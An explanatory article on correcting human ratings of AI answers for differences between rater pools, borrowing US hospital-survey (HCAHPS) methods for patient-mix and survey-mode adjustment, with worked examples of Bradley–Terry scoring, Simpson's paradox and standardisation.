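# Case-mix adjustment of AI feedback from different rater pools

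## How ratings of AI answers become a score, and where the mix of raters enters

Case-mix adjustment corrects a score for the mix of people and cases behind it, so that scores can be compared. The method comes from health care, where patients rate the hospitals that treated them. Some kinds of patients give higher marks than others for the same care, so a hospital's raw score reflects its patients as well as its care. AI developers face a similar problem when they use people's ratings of answers to compare and train AI systems, because those ratings come from different people judging different prompts in different settings.

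### Who rates AI answers

A rater pool is a group of people recruited in the same way to judge AI answers. Most ratings come from contractors, volunteers on public leaderboards, or users of a product.

Feedback for training has usually come from contractors paid by AI companies. The companies usually give them written instructions on what counts as a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) propose users' reactions as a further source, arguing that such annotators' judgements "may not reflect the priorities of everyday users".

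The best-known volunteer pool belongs to Chatbot Arena, a free website now called Arena. Visitors type any prompt and see answers from two unnamed models side by side. They vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learn which models they were. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people in its first nine months. They expected these people to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that the prompts might not resemble those of working products. The site has since grown a great deal. LMArena (2026), the company that runs it and sells evaluations to AI developers, claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries in a funding announcement. That figure counts users rather than voters, and the wide spread of countries does not make the voters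 typical of people who use AI products.

Product users rate answers in passing. OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes using them to compare a candidate model with the current one in small trials and to supply a signal for training. Very few answers receive such a rating. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction, and Han and colleagues found one on roughly 0.1% of the model's messages. The hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them when ending a conversation warmly. The user population, meaning everyone who uses the product for their own purposes, is therefore much larger and more varied than the group that leaves feedback.

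### Absolute and pairwise ratings

In an absolute rating, a rater judges one answer by itself, with a thumbs-up, a mark from 1 to 5, or a position on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's score is its average mark or its share of approvals. Absolute ratings suit products, where a user normally sees one answer at a time, but their meaning depends on each rater's own idea of what deserves a 4. They can also bunch at one end of the scale, which makes it hard to tell a good system from a better one. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human marks, annotators gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

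In a pairwise comparison, a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chiang and colleagues chose this form for Chatbot Arena because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to a consistent marking standard. A rater who is generous to everything is generous to both answers, so the generosity cancels out. But a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was any good, which is one reason for the "both are bad" button.

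Turning votes into scores takes a statistical model. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Analysts can also calculate the lead from the votes. If A wins three votes out of four against B, its lead is the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds, or about 1.1. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter, and analysts usually fix one score at zero.

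To build a leaderboard, a computer searches for the set of scores, one per AI model, that makes the recorded votes most probable. News reports often call these Elo scores, after the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena used before it switched to Bradley–Terry.

A reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score AI answers, applies the same formula to single answers. Developers then use its scores to train an AI system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual design. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Because the reward model takes the text as input, it can score answers that no person has rated. Developers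 can also train reward models on absolute ratings. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on annotators' pairwise choices, with the Bradley–Terry formula, and another to predict the probability that an answer would earn a heart.

The formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all annotators share the same preferences, so a vote means the same thing whoever cast it. If that assumption is false, the fitted scores reflect a blend of the preferences of whoever happened to vote, in proportion to how many votes each person cast.

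Chatbot Arena's 2024 method corrected for a different imbalance. The site showed some pairs of models more often than others, concentrating votes where the ranking was least certain. Its operators then weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair, so that the scores reflected all pairs as if they had been shown equally often. Doing the same for voters is harder because the operators set the chance of showing each pair but do not control who visits the site.

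### How the mix can reverse a result

Suppose a company asks its contractors and its users whether they approve of answers from two models, A and B. Contractors approve more often than users do, and both pools approve of A more often than B. Most of A's ratings come from users because it has been on trial in the product, while most of B's come from contractors.

| | Contractors approve | Users approve | Share of ratings from contractors | Pooled score | Score at equal shares |
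|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 20% | 64% | 70% |
| Model B | 75% | 55% | 80% | 71% | 65% |

Pooling all the ratings gives A a score of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64%, and B a score of 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71%. B appears to lead by 7 points, although A leads by 5 points in each pool. Contractors' approval rates are 20 points higher than users' for both A and B, and contractors' share of the ratings is 60 percentage points higher for B. This difference in mix adds 0.6 × 20 = 12 points to B's score relative to A's, which turns B's 5-point deficit into a 7-point lead. With these approval rates, B scores higher than A whenever the contractors' share is more than 25 percentage points higher for B than for A.

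This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. Colin Blyth named it in 1972 after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, according to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021). Adding more ratings in the same proportions would not correct the wrong order, and would make it look more certain.

The remedy is to compute both models' scores as if their ratings came from the same mix of raters. With half the weight on each pool, A scores 70% and B 65%, which restores A's 5-point lead. This is called standardisation, and it is one of the simplest forms of case-mix adjustment. In *The Rationale for Case-Mix and Mode Adjustments to AHRQ's CAHPS Surveys*, Elliott describes a similar method for hospitals, in which a statistical model predicts what each hospital's ratings would have been for a standard patient or population.

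An adjusted score's target population is the people and prompts it is meant to describe. Equal shares were an arbitrary choice here. A company that cares only about its users would put all the weight on them and report 60% for A and 55% for B, while one that wanted to match its contractors' ratings would report 80% and 75%. A leads by 5 points under any weighting, because in this example both pools favor A by the same margin and differ only in how generously they rate. If users had preferred B, the choice of target population could have changed which model scored higher.

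Standardisation also needs some ratings in every cell of the table. If only users had rated A and only contractors had rated B, the company would have 60% for A and 75% for B, and it could not work out from those two numbers how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the pools.

### Removing a bias and choosing an average

In the example, different people rated the two systems, and this difference in raters had nothing to do with the systems' quality. Adjustment removes the resulting bias, which a fair comparison requires. Anyone who wants to know which model is better has reason to want this correction, whatever they think about whose opinion should count.

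The same bias can arise when models join a leaderboard at different times. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site ITHome, in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the top of Arena's overall ranking with 4,892 votes, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in seventh place with 84,095. The older model had months longer to collect its votes, presumably in part from different visitors with different prompts. Neither the vote counts nor the margins of error beside the scores show whether the visitors changed enough to matter. The margins reflect the number of votes but don't account for changes in who votes.

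If every rater judges both systems, the mix of raters is the same for both, so there is no bias between them to remove. The average still reflects only the raters who took part, though, and a developer may want to know what some other group thinks, so adjustment in this case means choosing which group's average to report.

Chiang and colleagues took battles that Chatbot Arena's visitors had already judged and asked graduate students at Berkeley, as experts, to judge them again. The students couldn't see the models' names and could check facts with a search engine. Visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these figures to leads of about 1.5 points for the visitors and 2.1 and 1.9 for the experts. Visitors and experts therefore agree on which model is better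 but differ on how far ahead it is. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors, so the experts' figures may be the better guide to accuracy, though the visitors' figure is still the better guide to what visitors prefer.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a larger comparison. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. When the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the pools picked opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Yet the six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever pool's votes were used. Jha warns against being reassured by this, because changing pools moved individual models' win rates by up to 2.8 percentage points, and the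 six models happened to be far enough apart to keep their places. He calculates that if shifts of the same size affected ten evenly spaced models, there would be an 86% chance that at least one changed places. The exact figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates from six models and assumes that the shifts are independent, but the reasoning is sound, since a smaller change of raters can reorder models that are closer together.

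Leaving the ratings unadjusted is also a choice of average, one that weights each group by its number of ratings, which often reflects recruitment and cost. In a simulation with two groups of annotators who judge differently, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that the signal shared across the whole pool was mainly the larger group's judgement. An automated judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed as a substitute for a human annotator, while one that ignored the smaller group did pass. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues for publishing several rankings, each covering people or tasks for which preferences agree, so that opposing preferences stay visible. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem as deciding whether to estimate the average preference, that of a subgroup, that of each person, or some compromise. That choice depends on what the score is for,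 though data can show how much it affects the result.

### The hospital analogy

In the comparison with hospital surveys, the AI system corresponds to the hospital, and the raters and their prompts correspond to the patients. A person who brings a hard legal question may be as hard to satisfy as a patient who arrives very ill. The collection setting (the interface, payment and instructions) corresponds to the survey mode (post, telephone or web). A mode effect is a difference in ratings that comes from the setting rather than from who gave them. The US hospital survey adjusts for both patient mix and mode before it publishes results, according to HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026).

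AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because a rater can compare two systems' answers to the same prompt, while a patient cannot have the same operation in two places. A company can also give identical answers to contractors and users. But the two pools usually differ in several ways at once. Contractors are different people from users, often judge prompts that somebody else wrote, and work for pay and under instructions. Any of these differences could explain the 20-point gap between the pools in the example. Standardising by pool removes the gap from the comparison of A with B but does not reveal its cause, which a developer would need to know to predict how users would rate a model that only contractors have seen.

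## How hospitals adjust satisfaction scores

The US hospital survey, the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS), has separate corrections for who answered and for how the hospital collected the answers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, publishes the results. CMS uses the survey's 32 questions to calculate eleven measures for each hospital, including communication with nurses, cleanliness, and patients' overall rating of the hospital from 0 to 10. For each measure, it publishes figures including the top-box score, which is the percentage of patients who gave the most positive response (a 9 or 10 for the overall rating).

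### From answers to a published score

CMS adjusts scores each quarter, starting with the survey mode. Hospitals can survey patients by post, by phone, by post with phone calls to those who don't reply, or by an emailed web survey with follow-up by post, phone or both. CMS converts the scores to the level it would expect from a postal survey. Patients tend to give higher marks over the phone, so if a hospital surveys only by phone, CMS subtracts 3.2 points from its top-box score for the overall rating. For the other modes, the correction to this measure ranges from −0.3 to +1.1 points. The phone correction is larger for some other measures, such as the restfulness of the hospital, where it is −7.2 points.

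With a web survey, the correction also depends on how many patients have a valid email address, because those without one are contacted only in the follow-up. If a hospital surveys by web and then by phone, CMS adds 1.1 points for patients with an address and subtracts 3.2 points, the phone correction, for the rest. If 60% of patients have an address, the hospital's correction is 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 3.2 = −0.6 points.

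CMS then adjusts for patient mix, using a linear regression on that quarter's answers from all reporting hospitals. The regression estimates how much each patient characteristic raises or lowers the chance of a top-box answer, holding the other characteristics constant. The adjustment is the estimate with its sign reversed, so a characteristic associated with high marks gets a negative adjustment. HCAHPS gives the following adjustments for the overall rating in the October 2026 results, which cover patients discharged during 2025.

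| Adjuster | Adjustment to the overall rating, in points | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Education, from 1 (8th grade or less) to 6 (more than a 4-year degree) | +2.92 per level | 3.773 |
| Self-rated health, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor) | +5.12 per level | 2.959 |
| Self-rated mental health, on the same scale | +4.56 per level | 2.342 |
| Planned stay | −7.18 | 20.35% of patients |
| Response percentile (how late the patient replied) | +0.16 per percentile point | 13.93 |
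| Language spoken at home, compared with English | Spanish −13.27, Chinese +0.96, another language −2.78 | 93.48% speak English |
| Age, in seven bands compared with 85 and over | From +15.83 (18–24) to −1.56 (75–84) | 14.51% are 85 or over |
| Sex and type of care, compared with women in medical care | From −0.84 (men in medical care) to −7.93 (maternity) | 38.45% are women in medical care |
| Type of care combined with age | Surgery −0.01, maternity +1.50 per age band for recommending the hospital; −0.03 and +1.72 for the overall rating | 1.317 and 0.150 |

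Planned stay became an adjuster starting with discharges from January 2025. It is based on a question about whether the patient had planned the stay in advance, and only "Yes, definitely" counts as planned. The figure of −7.18 means that the share of patients giving a 9 or 10 was 7.18 percentage points higher among those with planned stays than among otherwise similar patients. Elliott, Beckett and colleagues (2025) found in *Updated Adjustment of the HCAHPS Survey for New Modes of Survey Administration* that this characteristic made a difference beyond the adjusters already in the model.

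The last row of the table allows the effect of age to differ by type of care. For the overall rating, the correction for a maternity patient aged 18 to 24 is 6.2 points lower than for a woman of the same age in medical care. At ages 35 to 44, the difference is only 2.8 points.

A hospital's total correction depends on how far its patients differ from the national average:

y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁)

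In this formula, y is the hospital's score after the mode correction and y′ is the adjusted score. Each a is an adjustment from the table, h is the hospital's average for that characteristic, and m is the national average. The formula has 21 terms because every language, age band and type of care needs its own, except the reference categories. A hospital whose patients match the national average on every characteristic gets no adjustment. The target population is therefore all patients who answered the survey at the reporting hospitals.

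Finally, CMS combines four quarters into one score, weighting each quarter by its share of the hospital's eligible patients. CMS's *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026) give the example of a hospital that scored 72.35, 67.26, 75.94 and 79.20 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 4, 7, 8 and 5 eligible patients. The weighted average is 73.49, which CMS rounds to 73, while a plain average would round to 74. The weights count eligible patients whether or not they replied, so a quarter with an unusually high response rate has no extra influence.

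### A worked example

Suppose Hospital C has a top-box score of 70% for the overall rating after mode adjustment, and Hospital D has 68%. Compared with the national average, Hospital C has more planned stays and healthier patients, while Hospital D has fewer planned stays and sicker patients. Both match the average on everything else.

| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Score after mode adjustment | 70% | 68% |
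| Planned stays | 40% | 10% |
| Correction for planned stays | −7.18 × (0.40 − 0.2035) = −1.4 | −7.18 × (0.10 − 0.2035) = +0.7 |
| Mean self-rated health (higher is worse) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Correction for health | 5.12 × (2.6 − 2.959) = −1.8 | 5.12 × (3.2 − 2.959) = +1.2 |
| Adjusted score | 66.8% | 70.0% |

Hospital C's 2-point lead becomes a 3.2-point deficit. CMS rounds only after making every adjustment, so it would publish 67% and 70%. CMS's own calculation could differ slightly, because it adjusts each quarter separately and the published tables average four quarters.

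The national averages have no effect on the gap between the two hospitals. Subtracting one hospital's formula from the other's removes every m:

y′(C) − y′(D) = y(C) − y(D) + the sum of a × (h(C) − h(D))

As with the two AI models in the earlier example, the choice of target population therefore doesn't change the hospitals' ranking, but only because CMS applies the same adjustments to all of them.

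### Why mode needed an experiment

CMS re-estimates the patient-mix adjustments from each quarter's ordinary survey data. The mode adjustments come from a randomised experiment and stay fixed until CMS replaces them. According to HCAHPS, adjusting for patient mix does not require an experiment. Patients of different ages, languages and states of health attend the same hospital, so an analyst can compare their ratings of the same staff and building. But each hospital chooses its own survey mode. If hospitals that survey by phone score higher than those that survey by post, the phone may be the cause, or better hospitals may prefer the phone. Randomly assigning patients within a hospital to different modes separates the two explanations. AI developers would need a similar experiment to separate the effect of a rating interface from the effect of the people who use it.

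CMS has run three experiments comparing survey modes. According to CMS's *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj*, the one in 2006 covered 27,229 discharges from 45 hospitals and tested four modes: post, phone, post with phone follow-up, and an automated phone system. CMS also used the data to develop and check the patient-mix model. In *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse on CAHPS Hospital Survey Scores* (2009), Elliott, Zaslavsky and colleagues described how they derived the original adjustments from the 2006 data. CMS tested the same four modes in 2016, with 25,504 discharges from 51 hospitals.

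The 2021 experiment added web surveys. According to CMS's *What's New* (2026), CMS randomly assigned patients within each hospital to six groups, one for each survey mode that hospitals can now use. Patients in the web-then-phone group received three emails in the first week, and those who had not replied began to receive calls on day 10. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* reports a sample of 36,001 patients from 46 hospitals, of whom 34,335 were eligible.

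CMS estimated the mode effects by fitting a regression for each measure, with the patient-mix adjusters and a separate constant for each hospital (*Updates to HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustments, Effective January 2023*, 2023). The constants absorb overall differences between hospitals, so the estimates come from comparing patients of the same hospital. Elliott and colleagues found that phone-only patients, and web-then-phone patients without an email address, answered more positively than patients in the postal group. The other effects were generally small, some positive and some negative.

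Most hospitals in the experiment were large because CMS needed enough patients from each one. Of these hospitals, 91% had at least 200 beds, compared with 28% of all hospitals in the survey. Applying the results to small hospitals assumes that their patients react to a phone call or a web form the same way patients at large hospitals do.

Mode effects can also change over time. CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustment* lists the corrections used before January 2023, which came from the 2016 experiment. For the overall rating, they were −2.0 points for phone and −3.0 for post with phone follow-up. The current figures are −3.2 and +0.9, so the correction for post with phone follow-up has changed sign. CMS suggests that the results for this mode may depend on which patients take part and whether they answer by post or by phone. Chance may account for some of the change, but a correction from one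 experiment needs checking after a few years.

CMS first used the 2021 results to revise the phone and mixed-mode adjustments for discharges from January 2023 onward. It issued the current adjustments, which apply to discharges from January 2025 onward, when hospitals began to use web surveys. HCAHPS's patient-mix document for October 2026 still cites a 2008 report for the mode adjustments. That citation appears outdated, because the technical notes CMS posted the same day contain the 2025 adjustments for the web modes.

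According to HCAHPS, mode adjustments are generally larger than patient-mix adjustments. The phone correction applies to every patient in a phone-only hospital. The adjustment for patients who speak Spanish at home is −13.27 points, but it applies only to the hospital's difference from the national average, so a hospital where the share of Spanish speakers is 10 percentage points above average loses 1.3 points. HCAHPS's generalization fits phone surveys better than the other modes, whose corrections to the overall rating are now at most 1.1 points. An unusual mix of patients can easily outweigh a correction of that size, as it does for Hospital C.

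### How far adjustment moves rankings

Two English studies compared full hospital rankings before and after adjustment, and both found that most hospitals kept roughly the same rank. *Case-mix Adjustment of Patient Reported Experience Measures (PREMs)* (Obas, Storari and Giuliani, 2025) summarises both in a review of seven European studies. The review was written for Swiss hospitals, which still compare patients' ratings without adjustment.

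Both studies used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is the proportion of hospital pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the proportion that are in the opposite order. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when half the pairs are in the opposite order.

Abel, Saunders and Lyratzopoulos (2014) analysed answers from 69,086 cancer patients at 160 hospitals. They adjusted for age, gender, ethnic group and type of cancer, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.84 between the adjusted and unadjusted hospital rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that 8% of hospital pairs changed order. About 5% of hospitals moved out of the top or bottom fifth, which matters to those hospitals even if the ranking as a whole looks stable.

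Raleigh, Sizmur and colleagues (2015) studied 57,915 patients of 142 trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. They compared the trusts' unadjusted scores with scores adjusted by standardisation and by regression. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, so between 3% and 15% of pairs of trusts changed order. With regression, 14% of trusts had discordant ranks. The adjusted scores were also closer together, which suggests that patient mix produced some of the apparent differences between trusts.

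Adjustment can matter more when the places being compared have very different patients. Saunders, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2014) compared cancer patients treated in London with those treated elsewhere in England. On one question, the odds of a positive answer in London were 0.68 times those elsewhere before adjustment and 0.83 times after it, so adjustment removed about half the difference on a logarithmic scale.

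*Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations Lead to Unfair Performance Comparisons?* (Saunders, Elliott and colleagues, 2015), another English study, found that patient mix explained 58% of the variation in response rates. The Swiss review also cites this figure, but as the share of differences between hospitals that patient mix explains, though it doesn't measure how patients rated their care. The study describes differences in patient mix between English hospitals as relatively small. The high taus are therefore weak evidence about AI ratings, since contractors and product users may differ much more than the patients of two English hospitals do.

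### Removing real differences in care

A group of patients may give low marks because its members are hard to please or because hospitals treat them worse, and the regression makes the same adjustment for both. If emergency patients receive less attention everywhere, part of the adjustment for whether a stay was planned offsets the low marks hospitals received for giving those patients poorer care.

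de Boer, van der Hoek and colleagues (2017), in *Do effects of common case-mix adjusters on patient experiences vary across patient groups?*, set out an argument for adjusting even then. If every hospital treats the group worse by the same amount, the difference is no reason to prefer one hospital to another. But they add that adjustment may also weaken hospitals' incentive to improve care for that group. Obas and colleagues describe the dilemma from both sides. Critics see adjustment as permission to give some patients poorer care, while hospitals with many critical patients may lose income and staff without it.

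The risk is greater when the adjuster is a characteristic of the hospital. In the London comparison, a gap remained after adjusting for patients' characteristics. Adding "located in London" as an adjuster would remove that gap, including any part caused by worse care. In Switzerland, ratings at university hospitals in the French-speaking and German-speaking regions have differed consistently for ten years, and Obas and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was culture or care. Each hospital belongs to one region, so adjusting for region would also remove the effects of both.

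The HCAHPS patient-mix adjusters all describe patients, which avoids the most direct form of this mistake. Four studies in the Swiss review also recommended publishing adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side, which lets readers see how much a hospital's position depends on the adjustment.

Groenewegen and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for deciding which characteristics to use, and Obas and colleagues recommend it for Switzerland. A characteristic passes if it meets all of these conditions:

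- It affects patients' ratings.
- Its effect is similar from one hospital to another. If the variation in its effect exceeds 25% of the total variance, the hospitals may really be treating the group differently.
- Its share or average differs between hospitals, since a characteristic that is the same everywhere cannot distort a comparison.

The test can detect when some hospitals treat a group worse than others do, but not when all hospitals treat it equally badly, because the characteristic then has the same effect on ratings everywhere and passes the test. Side-by-side publication remains useful for that reason. The third condition also has a drawback, as de Boer and colleagues point out, because a characteristic that is evenly spread today may not be in the next survey or after a new hospital is added.

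### Adjusters that work differently in different groups

A single adjustment for each characteristic assumes that the characteristic has the same effect on ratings everywhere. Jon Nicholl, a British health researcher, named this assumption the "constant risk fallacy". When the assumption is false, adjustment can add error instead of removing it. Suppose a hospital's patients are half a level healthier than the national average. HCAHPS would deduct 5.12 × 0.5 = 2.6 points from its overall rating because healthier patients generally give higher ratings. If health doesn't affect ratings at that hospital, the whole deduction is an error.

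de Boer and colleagues tested the assumption on 145,578 responses to Dutch surveys from 2007 to 2013. The respondents belonged to 32 patient groups, from ambulance users to nursing-home residents, and all had rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers estimated the average effect of each characteristic and how much that effect varied between groups.

| Comparison | Average difference in rating | Range expected to cover 95% of patient groups |
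|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | +0.11 | −0.08 to +0.29 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with under 45 | +0.46 | −0.10 to +1.02 |
| High education, compared with low | −0.27 | −0.58 to +0.04 |
| Good or excellent health, compared with fair or poor | +0.24 | −0.21 to +0.68 |

Every range includes zero, so each characteristic may have no effect, or the opposite effect, in some groups. Among patients with a slipped disc, those in good health rated their care 0.72 points higher than those in poor health, but among cataract patients they rated it 0.33 points lower. De Boer and colleagues conclude that older or less educated people do not simply tend to give high marks in general.

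Their analysis examined one characteristic at a time, so some of the variation may come from other differences between the groups. The 32 groups are also more varied than the patients of general hospitals, where the problem may be smaller. HCAHPS addresses part of the problem by letting the effect of age differ between medical, surgical and maternity care. It also re-estimates the adjustments each quarter to keep them current, but still applies the same ones to every hospital.

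If the effects differ between hospitals, the national averages no longer cancel out of the comparison, and the choice of target population can change the ranking. For example, a hospital that is especially good at caring for sick patients would rank higher if the target population had many of them.

### Patients who do not reply

Adjustment uses the answers of patients who replied, but those who did not may have had different experiences. *Evaluation of non-response to the In-Center Hemodialysis Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers* reports significant differences between patients who did and did not answer a US dialysis survey, and warns that these could affect dialysis centres' scores.

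Saunders and colleagues examined nonresponse in England's 2010 cancer survey, using hospital records on everyone who received a questionnaire. Overall, 67% replied, but the rate ranged from 39% to 77% between hospitals. Hospitals with higher response rates tended to have better scores. The researchers predicted the missing patients' answers from their age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and neighbourhood, and from the tendency of slower repliers to give poorer ratings. They then recalculated each hospital's score as if everyone had replied.

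The average score fell by 2.4%, and the agreement between the old and new rankings ranged from 90% to 98%, depending on the question. Scores fell further at hospitals with low response rates, which widened the gaps between hospitals. Missing replies had therefore made the weaker hospitals look somewhat better than they were. Saunders and colleagues think that well-run hospitals may both give better care and keep more accurate addresses, which would explain why hospitals with higher response rates also tend to have higher scores.

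HCAHPS makes a partial correction through the response percentile. Each month, CMS ranks a hospital's replies by how long they took and expresses each rank as a percentage of the number of patients in the sample. If 60 patients out of 300 reply, their average percentile is about 10, and if 120 reply, it is about 20. The correction to the overall rating is 0.16 points per percentile, so the hospital with more replies gets 1.6 points more. This offsets the lower marks that slower patients tend to give, so persuading more of them to answer does not lower a hospital's adjusted rating.

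Neither method can correct for patients who don't respond because of the care they received, if their age, health and other recorded characteristics don't reveal this. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that only answers from those patients could show whether their opinions differ, and that the effort needed to get those answers might change them. Their reassuring result also comes from a survey that two-thirds of patients answered. They put the HCAHPS response rate at 33%, and users of AI products rate a much smaller share of the answers they receive, so missing opinions could bias those ratings far more.

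## Which differences between raters change a comparison of AI systems

The hospital adjustment corrects for groups of patients who tend to give higher or lower marks whichever hospital treats them. Raters of AI answers also differ in generosity, but this doesn't affect the result when one person compares two answers. Other differences still do, such as how sharply raters separate good answers from bad ones and which kinds of answer they like.

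### The parts of a rating

A simple model divides a rating into four parts:

rating = leniency + slope × quality + rater–answer interaction + noise

Leniency is the rater's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. The slope measures how strongly the rater responds to an answer's quality, so a rater with a slope of 2 spreads the same answers twice as far apart as a rater with a slope of 1. The rater–answer interaction is the rater's particular liking or dislike for an answer, for instance because it uses bulleted lists. Noise, which can be large, is whatever would change if the same rater judged the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

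High ratings could come from generous raters or good answers, so the model needs a reference point. One convention is to set the average leniency in the target population to 0, the average slope to 1, and the average interaction with each answer to 0. An answer's quality is then the average rating the target population would give it, so it depends on which population is the target.

Suppose the same rater judges answers A and B. Subtracting one rating from the other gives:

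rating of A − rating of B = slope × (quality of A − quality of B) + (interaction with A − interaction with B) + difference in noise

Leniency is the same in both ratings, so it cancels out of their difference, but the slope and the interaction remain. The table shows the effect of each when A is one point better than B, ignoring noise.

| | Quality | Rater 1: leniency 2, slope 1 | Rater 2: leniency 0, slope 0.5 | Rater 3: like rater 2, but takes off 1 point for A's format |
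|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer B | 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A − B | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Rater 1's generosity does not change the gap between systems A and B. Rater 2's low slope halves the gap but leaves A ahead. Only rater 3's dislike of the format puts B ahead.

The cancellation is exact only if the scale leaves raters room to score answers higher or lower. A generous rater who gives a good answer 5 out of 5 can't give a better one a higher score. Asking raters directly which answer is better avoids this problem.

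Interactions can come from task wording as well as taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could apply that reading consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. If contractors get written instructions defining "helpful" and users get none, the two pools may prefer different answers partly because of a mode effect.

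### What this means for adjustment

A hospital-style correction for generosity suits absolute ratings but does nothing for pairwise data, because a rater's leniency raises both answers equally and cancels out. If an analyst added the rater's age to the Bradley–Terry formula, the new term would measure whether older people more often choose the answer on the left. To find out whether age affects the comparison, the analyst has to add an interaction term for each model and age group, so that the models' scores can vary with age.

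Differences in slope need attention too. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each rater a slope:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (score A − score B)))

If A leads by one point, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance that the rater prefers A from 73% to 62%. A rater with a slope of 0 chooses at random. Votes alone don't show whether a rater has a low slope or a lot of noise, because both move the result towards 50%.

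If all raters judge the same pairs, positive slopes change the size of a lead but not its direction. If different raters judge different pairs, differences in slope can also change the ranking. Suppose model A is 1 point better than model C, and model B is 1.5 points better than C. Raters with a slope of 1 compare A with C, and A wins 73% of the votes. Raters with a slope of 0.5 compare B with C, and B wins 68%. A standard Bradley–Terry analysis would wrongly rank A above B.

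### When the mix of raters biases a comparison

Now suppose that different people rate A and B, and that everyone has a slope of 1. Apart from noise, the difference between the two average ratings has three components:

average for A − average for B = quality gap + leniency gap + interaction gap

The leniency gap is the difference in average generosity between A's raters and B's raters. If the developer assigns answers to raters at random, the same pool rates both models and this gap is zero on average. Random assignment does not remove the interaction gap, which is the extent to which this pool favours A over B more than the target population does. The comparison is therefore fair for this pool, but its result is the pool's average, which may differ from the target population's. The same holds if each rater judges a randomly chosen pair of answers.

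Letting raters choose which model to use creates a bias that is harder to remove. Suppose 70% of raters prefer model A's style and 30% prefer model B's, and all of them would give 8 out of 10 to the model they prefer and 5 to the other. Under random assignment, A would average 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 and B would average 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. If all raters choose the model they prefer, both models average 8 and A's lead disappears. Weighting the raters by age or language could not restore it, because nobody has rated the model they like less.

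Public leaderboards avoid this by choosing which models each person compares and hiding the models' names. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes one such leaderboard, HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that sells access to research participants. On HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Participants chose their own topic, and the site sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once.

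HUMAINE did not assign pairs purely at random, however. It ran a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups, and in each one its software favoured pairs with the least certain result. If young people were evenly split on a pair and older people had a clear favourite, young people would see that pair more often. Pooling all the votes would then give each pair a different mix of raters. Petrova and colleagues address this by giving each model an overall score and adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. This protects the comparison from imbalances in those characteristics but not in others.

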